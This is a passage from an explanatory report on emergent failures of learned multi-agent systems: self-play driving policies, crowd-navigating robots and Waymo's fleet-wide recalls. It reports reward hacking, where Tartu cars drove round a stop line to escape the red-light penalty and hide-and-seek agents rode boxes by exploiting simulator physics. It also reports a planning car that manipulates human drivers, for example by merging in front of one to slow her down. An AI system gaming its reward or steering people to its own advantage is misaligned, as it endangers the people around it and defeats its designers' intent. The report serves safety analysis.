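Altmann and colleagues trace both failures to the way people build such systems. A designer has a goal for the whole group, $\mathcal{F}^*$. The agents act on local information and can't work out their own part from $\mathcal{F}^*$, so the designer splits it into local specifications $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_1, \dots, \hat{\mathcal{F}}_n$, mainly by choosing what each agent observes and what earns it a reward. This split is an approximation. Training then approximates again, because it produces policies that satisfy their local specifications only most of the time or under certain conditions. Emergent failures can come from the split alone, since

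$$\hat{\mathcal{F}}_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \hat{\mathcal{F}}_n \neq \mathcal{F}^*.$$

Agents that fully satisfy their local specifications can therefore still miss the group's goal. In the doorway experiment, each agent does what it is rewarded for, but neither is rewarded for letting the other through, so more training would not have fixed this failure. Only six of the ten doorway training runs converged, but that is an ordinary training problem, which more training or a better algorithm might fix.

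These agents never practised together. If they had trained on the same map, each would have lost 30 points whenever they blocked the door, and they would probably have learned to avoid it. Self-play provides this practice by training an agent with copies of itself. It tends to remove failures that reduce the copies' reward, but gives them no incentive to avoid other failures.

### Self-play cars and the traffic code

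Sisask and colleagues, who trained cars on the map of Tartu, looked for failures of this second sort. Their reward covered reaching waypoints, collisions, leaving the road, crossing red lights, harsh acceleration and keeping to the lane. It had no term for stop lines because the map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Most of these in Tartu are yield signs, where a car has to stop only if somebody is coming, so a penalty for not stopping would often have punished correct driving. The cars could still observe the lines, and the researchers checked whether they had learned to use them.

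Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts. One copy of the policy drove along the main road, and another approached from a side road with a stop line. The cars were positioned so that they would crash if both kept a constant speed. No cars crashed, but in 59% of the scenes the main-road car gave way to the side-road car, which should have yielded. In the other 41%, the side-road car gave way. The researchers then hid the stop lines from the cars and ran every scene again. The outcome changed in only one scene, where the side-road car now gave way.

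The 59% corresponds to 37 of the 63 scenes. Coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so the split gives no sign that stop lines affect who goes first. The cars weren't choosing at random, though, since 62 of the 63 outcomes stayed the same in the second round. Something else in each scene, perhaps speed, distance or angle, determines who goes first, and both copies respond to it compatibly. Sisask and colleagues did not identify this factor, so the coordination on this public road map is opaque.

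This policy would score perfectly on a test that counts collisions, but its priority rule has nothing to do with the traffic code and works because both drivers are copies of the policy. In 37 of the scenes the side-road car went first, and the cars avoided a crash because the main-road car slowed down. A human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait. If she kept her speed, that car might or might not brake, and a test between copies can't show which. The policy is also a problem when it drives on the main road, because a car that stops there for no visible reason may be hit from behind.

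Some evidence about other partners comes from CARLA, a driving simulator in which a separate program controls the surrounding traffic. The researchers watched recordings of 117 occasions on which their car broke the rule at a stop sign:

- In 62%, there was nobody it needed to yield to.
- In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

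The policy can therefore yield to vehicles that aren't copies of it, but it doesn't do so reliably.

Some cars learned to avoid the penalty for running red lights. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA. They estimate that about 84% came from a difference in scoring, because CARLA also counts cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed. In the other 16%, the car moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the stop line and entered the junction on red. The training simulator penalises a car for touching the stop line on red, but the line spans only the lane leading into the junction. Avoiding the penalty this way is *reward hacking*, scoring well in a way the designer didn't intend. Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights in the same tests, although its red-light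 reward seems to have been very similar, so the difference remains unexplained.

The reward also had no term for giving way to pedestrians. The car stopped in 39% of the 64 scenes where a person was waiting at a crosswalk. When the person was already crossing, the car stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind them in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85%. Passing behind someone is safe as long as they keep walking, as the simulated pedestrians always did, but a real pedestrian may turn back.

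### Which rules appear without anyone writing them?

Self-play produces some traffic rules. In 128 scenes, Sisask and colleagues started a car in the wrong lane for its next turn, and it moved to the correct lane in all but one. Pal, Philion and colleagues earlier trained simulated cars to reach their destinations quickly without colliding, in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020). The cars learned to use lanes and traffic lights and to keep safe distances, and at junctions the first to arrive left first about 85% of the time.

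Some details of the rules the cars learned were arbitrary. The cars observed a traffic light as one of three numbers, with no colours attached, so Pal and colleagues had to work out which number each trained policy treated as red before they could compare the cars with human drivers. On a simulated highway, the faster cars settled in the right-hand lane, which is normally the slow lane in countries that drive on the right.

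Pal and colleagues' results may also explain why the Tartu cars ignored the stop lines. In their study, cars relied more on lanes and lights when traffic was dense and sensors were noisy. Cars that could see well needed the light less, since they could often cross safely on red. The Tartu cars had perfect information about up to 63 objects within 100 metres, so two of them could settle who went first by watching each other. Sisask and colleagues say that training will have to include hidden objects and sensor errors before the policy can drive a real car. This might make stop lines useful to the cars, but nobody has tested it. Even then, the cars might use the lines differently from how the traffic code requires.

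### Sorting the failures by cause

Most of the Tartu failures come from gaps in the reward. The designers wanted cars to respect stop lines and pedestrians but didn't reward them for it, and the cars could get around the red-light penalty. Other self-play drivers have similar gaps. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports a policy that avoids collisions better than its baseline but doesn't necessarily keep to its lane or respect the right of way, because the reward covers neither. If designers notice such gaps, they can close them by adding reward terms or by anchoring the policy to human driving.

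A second group of failures comes from relying on others to cooperate. The better of the two Tartu policies collided with other vehicles 15 times in CARLA. Five of the collisions were side-swipes, three happened while it was overtaking in the oncoming lane, and two happened because it didn't yield at a four-way stop. In another simulator, researchers inspected 56 failures, and in 11% of them the car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. Moves like these can work when the other vehicles run the same policy, because those vehicles make room.

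The Tartu training suggests that a cautious car can't make up for a careless partner. The collision penalty varied at random from car to car, so some cars had little reason to be careful. Pairs with at least one car from the least careful tenth made up just under a fifth of all pairs but 49% of collisions. In those pairs, the other car's level of caution made little difference.

A famous example of *exploitation of the simulator* comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned a reward for touching objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes. After 75 million more,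 the seekers used ramps to climb in. About 10 million games later, the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before building.

Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that grabbed the box under it moved the box too. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. Someone inspecting the agents after 200 million games would have found no sign of box riding. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, said in a post about the experiment that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics.

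Box riding is harmless because it can't happen on a real floor, but the same kind of error matters more in a car. In Sisask and colleagues' early experiments, cars took sharp curves at speeds impossible in reality because the simulator didn't limit their grip. The researchers then added friction limits, so a car entering a bend too fast runs wide.

The last group is *deadlock*, where every agent waits for another to move, as at the doorway. The Tartu policy got into standoffs in CARLA when it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle, which was controlled by CARLA and not by a copy of the policy. Both vehicles braked in time, but then neither moved to clear the road. The policy became blocked in 17% of the CARLA scenarios, but some of these were tight turns where it stopped even though it had room to continue.

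Deadlock can outnumber collisions by a wide margin. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, started from a self-play driver trained on 100 billion steps and tested it on recorded street scenes with eight kinds of simulated traffic:

| Outcome | Scenes with the most interaction | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 68.4% | 75.6% |
| Ran out of time | 23.1% | 18.5% |
| At-fault collision | 3.8% | 1.9% |
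| Other collision | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Left the road | 0.2% | 2.2% |

In most of its failures, the car was still yielding or deadlocked when time ran out. The scenes last about nine seconds, so some of these cars might have moved a moment later, and the figures may overstate how often a car would be stuck permanently.

Another billion steps of ordinary self-play fixed only 4.9% of the timeouts in the scenes with the most interaction, while Wei and colleagues' method fixed 45.9%. Their method goes back to an earlier moment in a failed scene and lets the car try again in several styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps an attempt only if the car arrives safely and no other vehicle has a new or earlier accident, and trains the policy on those attempts. Setting the original driver to its aggressive style raised its score from 58.5 to 69.9 out of 100, but also raised at-fault collisions from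 3.75% to 4.38%. A test that counts only collisions will therefore tend to favour a driver that waits too long.

Deadlock is an outcome that any of the other causes can produce. The doorway deadlock came from a gap in what the agents observed and were rewarded for. In the overtaking standoffs, the policy may have relied on the other vehicle to back up.

### Does "emergent" mean more than "incompletely specified"?

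One view is that "emergence" is only a label for what people have failed to write down or work out. Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a talk about failures in complex systems, suspects that the term in this setting is "more glitter than substance". His example is the traffic jam, which looks like something new that appears only at the level of the crowd. Jams can be predicted from a model of individual drivers once it includes the rule that fast cars can't overtake in heavy traffic and have to brake. Altmann and colleagues' account fits this view, since they attribute such behaviour to the mismatch between local specifications and the global one.

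Better specifications can sometimes remove that mismatch. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that gives each agent a local obligation, chosen so that the group can't break its safety rule if every agent meets its obligation.

Vega and Nowzari (2025) go further in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, arguing that emergence is subjective because it depends on what an observer knows about how the behaviour came about. They compare a flock of starlings with a drone show in which 400 drones form the image of a bird. Engineers tend to call both swarms, while biologists exclude the drone show because of how its behaviour is produced. By this reasoning, the blocked doorway would surprise someone who tested each agent alone, but someone who counted the cells to the door could predict it.

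The other view is that some properties belong only to the group, so even careful study of the individual parts won't reveal them. Rushby himself gives the best argument for it. "Collision" has no meaning for a car's brakes or its steering, so a list of requirements for those parts can't contain it. Priority at a junction is similar, because a car alone there can't take anyone's turn. Rushby also describes how verified parts can fail together. Engineers may prove that A and B together have one safety property and that A and C together have another, and then find that C disturbs the interaction between A and B.

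Even with a complete specification, agents that learn together can behave in unstable ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns how much each action is worth. Under modest conditions, a single agent using it is guaranteed to reach the best policy. When several agents with partly conflicting interests use it, their policies can cycle without settling. Chaotic behaviour, where tiny differences at the start lead to very different results, can become the norm as the number of agents grows. Most of this evidence comes from small abstract games, so it is a poor guide to how often cars or robots would behave this way.

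The failures at the doorway, the stop lines, the red lights and the hide-and-seek shelter came from incomplete specification, because in each case somebody could name the missing rule afterwards. But people can name a rule without being able to train agents on it. The traffic code included the rule about side roads long before the Tartu cars started training, and Sisask and colleagues still have no general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line.

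## What changes when people react to the machines?

The corridor robot practised among simulated walkers who never learned anything about it, but real people respond to what it does. Within a single encounter, a person steps aside or speeds up depending on how the robot moves. Over weeks, the hospital's staff learn its habits. Some will walk straight at it if it always stops for them, or hang back if it cuts corners. Putting the robot to work therefore changes the behaviour that it forecasts and that its training assumed.

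The Markov game models the walker as part of the transition function $P$. Training searches for a policy $\pi$ with a high return under $P_0$, a transition function measured or guessed beforehand. Once the robot is in the corridor, people's habits depend on $\pi$, so the transition function changes to $P_\pi$. A safety claim should therefore be based on $J(\pi; P_\pi)$, the return among people who have adapted, but training and most testing measure $J(\pi; P_0)$. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that most work on safe robot learning omits this mutual influence.

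### The freezing robot

A robot can fail badly if it ignores how people react within an encounter. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied a failure known as the *freezing robot problem*, which develops as follows:

1. The robot forecasts each person's path separately, for example by assuming that she will keep her present speed and direction, give or take some random variation.
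2. The uncertainty grows the further ahead the robot looks. If it knows a walker's speed to within 0.3 metres per second, it knows her position four seconds from now only to within 1.2 metres.
3. The planner looks for a route that avoids every place where somebody might be. In a crowd, these places merge and cover the floor.
4. Every route now looks unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a long detour, although people are walking through the same crowd without difficulty.

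Better forecasts seem the obvious remedy. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis, shows why they aren't enough. The planner picks the robot's path $f^R$ to minimise the expected cost

$$J(f^R) = \int c(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n)\; p(f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z)\; df^1 \cdots df^n,$$

where $f^1, \dots, f^n$ are the paths of the $n$ people, $z$ is what the robot has observed so far, and $c$ adds up the length of the robot's path and penalties for collisions. Suppose the forecast is perfect, so the integral reduces to the cost for one known set of paths. Each extra person still takes up part of a fixed floor, so the lowest possible cost keeps rising with $n$. Three people walking abreast down a corridor leave no gap, and the planner concludes that it can't pass. The mistake is that $f^R$ doesn't appear in $p$. The forecast leaves out the fact that people will move over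 when they see a robot coming.

One way to put it in is to forecast people's paths given the robot's path, as though everybody will give way to whatever the robot chooses. Trautman rejects this because it produces an aggressive and possibly dangerous robot. He instead forecasts everyone together, with the robot as one more member of the crowd:

$$p(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z) \;\propto\; \prod_{i} p(f^i \mid z^i) \;\prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\left(1 - \alpha\, e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)^2/2h^2}\right).$$

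The first product contains the separate forecasts, including one for the robot. The second makes any set of paths less probable if two members of the crowd come close. Here $d_{ij}(\tau)$ is the distance between $i$ and $j$ at time $\tau$, $h$ is about the closest two pedestrians come in practice, and $\alpha$ is just under 1. With $\alpha = 0.99$, a pair in the same spot multiplies the probability by 0.01, a pair at distance $h$ by 0.40, and a pair at $3h$ by 0.99. In the most probable sets of paths, everybody therefore shifts a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in such a set and recalculates about ten times a second.

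This frees the robot only because the calculation assumes that people will make room. If someone doesn't, new observations gradually outweigh the assumption and the robot goes round her. Trautman's robot had time to adjust because it drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second. A car in city traffic might need a second to detect the error, and it would travel more than ten metres in that time.

### Trials in real crowds

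Trautman tested the planners in 488 runs at lunchtime in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to cross six metres of floor among diners, and signs at the entrances warned them about it. Trautman supervised, and counted a run as unsafe if he had to press the emergency stop because a collision looked imminent.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, detailed model of each diner | 126 | 63% |
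| Joint forecast, simpler model of each diner | 89 | 28% |
| Joint forecast, detailed model of each diner | 108 | 19% |

Joint forecasting with the simpler model beat separate forecasting with the detailed one, so allowing for cooperation mattered more than predicting individuals well. The planner with separate forecasts often crept along the walls, where its steering wasn't precise enough.

The true gap is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the planner with separate forecasts ran in denser crowds. Based on Trautman's counts at each density, the best joint planner would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs if both had faced the same mix of crowds, which is still half the rate of the planner with separate forecasts. When there were more than 0.8 diners per square metre, the best joint planner failed in all five of its runs. People steering the robot by remote control did better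 than any planner at every density.

Later methods reduce freezing, but they also depend on people. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to get a stuck robot moving again. *Frozone* (2020) describes a way of steering around areas where the robot might freeze, but states that no such method can avoid freezing altogether without human cooperation. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports 20 trips through a science museum on a holiday, often past about ten people, without collisions or freezing. The robot moved only while a supervisor walking beside it held its handle, so visitors may have made room for the supervisor.

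*From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) found that more accurate forecasts of people's movements did not make a robot significantly safer or faster in a small laboratory space. Some participants walked normally, some walked straight ahead without avoiding the robot, and some turned back suddenly. A neural network trained on recorded crowds forecast their movements better than a formula that assumes constant speed and direction. The network's average error was 0.26 metres against the formula's 0.39 for the normal walkers, and 0.35 against 0.46 for those who turned back.

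Poddar and colleagues suggest that the errors were still too large for such a tight space. They also point to the feedback between robot and crowd. The network forecasts everyone's path together, including the robot's, so when the planner sends the robot somewhere else, the forecast describes how people would have reacted to a movement the robot didn't make.

Simulated crowds yield too readily. Poddar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a standard crowd simulator, in which an agent that made no effort to avoid anyone was safer than agents that followed the simulator's avoidance rules, because everyone else got out of its way. A policy trained by trial and error in that crowd could learn not to avoid people.

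### Planning to change what people do

If people react to a machine, it can also choose its actions for the reactions they will produce. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a car that does this. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the method as a leader–follower game. The researchers first recorded people in a driving simulator and used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The result is a human reward $R_H$, a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the edge of the lane. The car then solves

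$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H), \qquad u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(u_R)\big),$$

where $x$ is the traffic situation, $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the actions of the car and the human driver, and $R_R$ is the car's own reward. For each action the car considers, it works out the driver's best reply, and it then picks the action whose reply suits it best.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that plans for how drivers will react to it. Nobody programmed any signals, but the car found ways to influence drivers. It merged in front of a driver to slow her down, blocked two lanes to move her into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. In a user study, people driving the other car changed their behaviour broadly as the car had planned. This kind of planning was more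 efficient than treating the driver as a moving obstacle. The car also probed drivers, for instance by inching forward at an intersection, to learn how each one drives.

The efficiency comes from relying on the driver to react. Suppose the car merges 10 metres ahead of a woman who is driving 5 metres per second faster. If she brakes at once, she can avoid contact by slowing at only 1.25 metres per second squared. If she takes a second to react, she needs 2.5. If she is looking at her phone and takes 1.8 seconds, she needs 12.5, which is more than ordinary car brakes can deliver. A car that treated her as a moving obstacle would have merged behind her and lost a few seconds. Probing drivers first reduces this risk, but a driver who was attentive during the probe can still look away afterwards.

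Self-play can produce the same reliance without any model of the driver, as the Tartu cars' collisions suggest.

### When people take advantage of cautious machines

People can also learn to exploit a machine. In 2018 the urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball analysed pedestrian crossings as a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually hold back because a human driver might be drunk or distracted, or might choose not to stop. Driverless cars will be risk-averse, so in this model pedestrians can step out in front of them with impunity, and the cars get slower in busy streets.

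A small change in how often cars yield can abruptly change how pedestrians behave. Suppose that crossing at once is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and being hit is worth −1,000. If cars yield with probability $y$, stepping out has an expected value of $y - 1000(1-y)$, which is positive only when $y$ is above about 0.999. A pedestrian who expects drivers to yield 99% of the time waits. If she learns that driverless cars yield 99.99% of the time, she steps out every time, so the safer cars encounter far more people in the road.

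Real pedestrians don't calculate like this, and courtesy and fear of the law also keep them from stepping out in front of cars. TRL, a British transport research laboratory that ran a simulator trial with 60 drivers, suggests that the effect may depend on how many automated cars are on the road and whether drivers can recognise them. People might treat an unmarked driverless car like any other car. The model and the simulator can't show how large the effect is on a real street. Measuring that would require counting how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars at the same crossings, and repeating the counts over several years.

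### Movements that people can read

Before people can cooperate with a machine, they have to work out what it is about to do. A movement is *legible* if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the intention behind it. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish this from *predictable* movement, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict. A robot that heads straight down the middle of a corridor is predictable to someone who knows it is going to the far end, but its path doesn't show her which side it will pass her on.

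Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, model a walker's belief that the robot has intention $g$, after seeing it move along path $s$, as

$$P(g \mid s) = \frac{e^{-C(s,g)/\lambda}}{\sum_{g'} e^{-C(s,g')/\lambda}}.$$

$C(s,g)$ measures how badly the path fits the intention, and $\lambda$ measures how inattentive the walker is. If $C$ is 1 for "pass on the left" and 2 for "pass on the right", an attentive walker with $\lambda = 0.25$ is 98% sure of left. A distracted one with $\lambda = 4$ is only 56% sure, so the robot has to exaggerate its movement to make its intention clear.

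Forty-five people walked back and forth along a hallway two metres wide, meeting a robot head-on each time. The robot used five different controllers. For each encounter, the researchers calculated how long before the closest approach the person and robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance, and how much of the avoiding the robot did.

| What the robot's movement signalled | Settled before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance |
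|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% |
| The side on which the two were already starting to pass | 1.63 s | 23% |

At normal walking speed, 1.63 seconds gives more than two metres of warning, and 0.28 seconds gives about 40 centimetres. Signalling the destination didn't help, since anyone in a hallway can guess it. The robot that chose its side at random broke the local convention about half the time and still settled encounters much earlier than the robots that didn't signal a side, so a clear signal can make up for a missing convention.

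A second group of 45 people listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. The advantage remained, at 2.35 seconds for the best controller against 0.81 without signalling, but unlike the first group, these walkers didn't rate the robots differently. Goyal and colleagues chose the timing measure after the experiment. When asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was heading, the undistracted walkers gave answers that didn't differ significantly between controllers. The robot moved slowly, at 0.33 metres per second, and met one person at a time.

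Engineers designed these signals by hand, whereas self-play rewards an agent for being understood by its copies, which may respond to differences in speed or angle that no person would notice. Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!* drew together five studies at a large warehouse and found that workers paid most attention to how the robots moved, including whether they moved consistently.

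### A safety claim can expire

A model of human behaviour can be right when engineers measure it and wrong a year later, even if the machine hasn't changed. Suppose a driverless car fails to stop for one in 10,000 people who step out in front of it. Before launch, 1% of pedestrians step out, so the car hits one person per million encounters. If people learn that the car nearly always stops and half of them start stepping out, the same car with the same failure rate hits 50 per million.

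Replaying recorded traffic can't show how people will adapt to the car, because the recordings were made before they had met it. Even professionals with formal instructions don't always respond as designers assume. Pilots, for example, sometimes disobey advisories from collision-avoidance systems. Adaptation can also help. In the kitchen experiments, people seem to have learned the agents' habits and partly made up for their faults.

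A claim about the car's safety therefore has to state its assumption about people as a checkable number, such as "at most 1% of pedestrians step out". The operator can measure this rate after launch with the cars' own cameras. If it reaches 5%, the car will hit five times as many people per encounter as the claim allowed, even if it still passes every pre-launch test.

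## What happens when a whole fleet runs the same policy?

A failure rate measured on one car can't simply be scaled up to a fleet, because cars that run the same software tend to fail together. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several units fail at once because they share a defect or meet the same trigger.

Suppose each of three cars misses a closed lane 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss the same closure with probability $0.01^3$, or one in a million. If they share a policy and see the same scene, then when one car misses the closure, the other two almost certainly miss it too, so the probability is close to 1%, about 10,000 times higher.

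Real fleets fall somewhere in between, since each car approaches the closure from a different position and in different traffic. A standard tool in reliability engineering, the *beta-factor model*, assumes that a share $\beta$ of each car's failures has a cause that affects every car at once. If $p$ is the probability that one car fails, then

$$P(\text{all three fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^3.$$

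With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this comes to about one in 1,000. Shared causes account for only a tenth of each car's misses but for nearly all the cases where all three cars miss the closure.

The average is 0.03 misses per closure in all of these cases, so a failure rate per car or per mile doesn't show the difference between them. The difference matters to road workers because three cars coming through the cones are harder to dodge than one.

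Human drivers' mistakes are also correlated. Badly placed cones can mislead a whole line of drivers, though some may avoid the mistake because they are better rested, know the road or see the car ahead get it wrong.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, opened freeways to its passengers in November 2025. In July 2026 it updated a recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 events in which cars drove into freeway construction zones:

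| Date in 2026 | Place | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |

Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. If all 13 had fallen at random over the 38 days, the chance of seven or more on one day would be below one in a million. The cars in each cluster must have had something in common.

The software was partly responsible. In Phoenix the cars drove past signs that closed the ramps, and in the Bay Area they drove between the cones that marked off a lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The layout of the closures may also have contributed. The notice doesn't include a count of human drivers who made the same mistake, so it's impossible to tell how much of the clustering came from the shared policy and how much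 from confusing cones.

### Repairing every car at once

Waymo can teach its whole fleet to spot a closed ramp, while a human driver who learns to do so doesn't pass the lesson on to anyone else. Waymo stopped freeway driving after the May events and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car down when it might be inside one. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June, and all 3,871 affected cars had the update by 29 June.

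After the repair, the cars kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days before the repair. The rate per freeway mile may still have fallen, because Waymo's freeway service had grown. Nobody outside the company can check this without the number of freeway miles in each period.

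On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, describes this as one incident, while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the cars entered on separate occasions. The next day another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo restricted its freeway driving that day, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the recall documents in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The three incursions of 9 November came after that restriction.

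On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. The DMV noted that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective actions by Waymo, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. To get the order lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

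Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV to resume. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars, its entire driverless fleet. As of 30 November it had no software remedy, so the cars were staying off freeways.

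A restriction of this kind narrows the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and can take effect much faster than a repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed, but still drove into it. That same day, Waymo restricted all 3,791 cars from such roads at times of elevated flood risk, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

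### Spreading a new fault

An update can also put the same fault into every car. Waymo's software includes a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. The feature had caused no known trouble with school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

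According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event followed on 22 September. Waymo engineers identified the cause in October and installed a fix on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Nobody was hit, but Waymo received 12 citations. The fault came from combining an old feature with a new predictor, so testing either one alone could have missed it.

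Operators limit this danger by releasing software to a few cars first. Suppose a new fault shows up once per 10,000 car-days of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars will produce it about every three days, but a trial group of 150 will produce it only about every 67 days, so a trial of a few weeks will probably miss it. Waymo's August release was out for several weeks before most of the fleet had it, and the company knows of no school-bus event from those weeks.

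Staged releases would cause another problem for cars that had learned to coordinate with each other, because old and new versions would share the streets during the release. This would amount to a cross-play test among the public.

The November 2025 correction doesn't seem to have fixed the problem either. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was loading children, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo had installed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

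When a repair works, fleet-wide learning has an advantage over human drivers, who would have to learn the same lesson one by one. In May 2026 a Waymo stopped for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. Waymo knows of no other collision from this fault, and by 6 November it had updated the whole fleet to address it.

### The San Francisco power cut

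Cars can also fail together without sharing a mistake if they all depend on the same limited help. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, leaving cars waiting at junctions for answers.

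At a city hearing in March 2026, officials cited Waymo's own count of 1,593 stoppages during San Francisco's December power outage. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each lasted at least two minutes. Just over 800 Waymos entered the affected area, an average of about two stoppages per car. The company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

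This example uses invented numbers to show how such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and 70 assistants each take two minutes to answer a request, so together they can answer 35 requests a minute.

- If a moving car asks for help every 30 minutes on average, about 50 cars are stopped at any moment, and each has an assistant.
- If it asks every 15 minutes, the assistants can't keep up. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 35 requests a minute. That happens when 525 cars are moving and 275 are stopped.

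Doubling the requests has increased the number of stopped cars more than fivefold. A test with one car, or even 50, would not have shown this, because the assistants would have answered immediately. Waymo declined to tell the hearing its ratio of remote operators to cars.

According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, staff had to retrieve stopped cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three Waymos hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

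The streets would have been jammed even without robotaxis, and most of the crossings went well. But the confirmation requests, which Waymo had introduced when its fleet was small to make each car more careful, helped to stop hundreds of cars. The company has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

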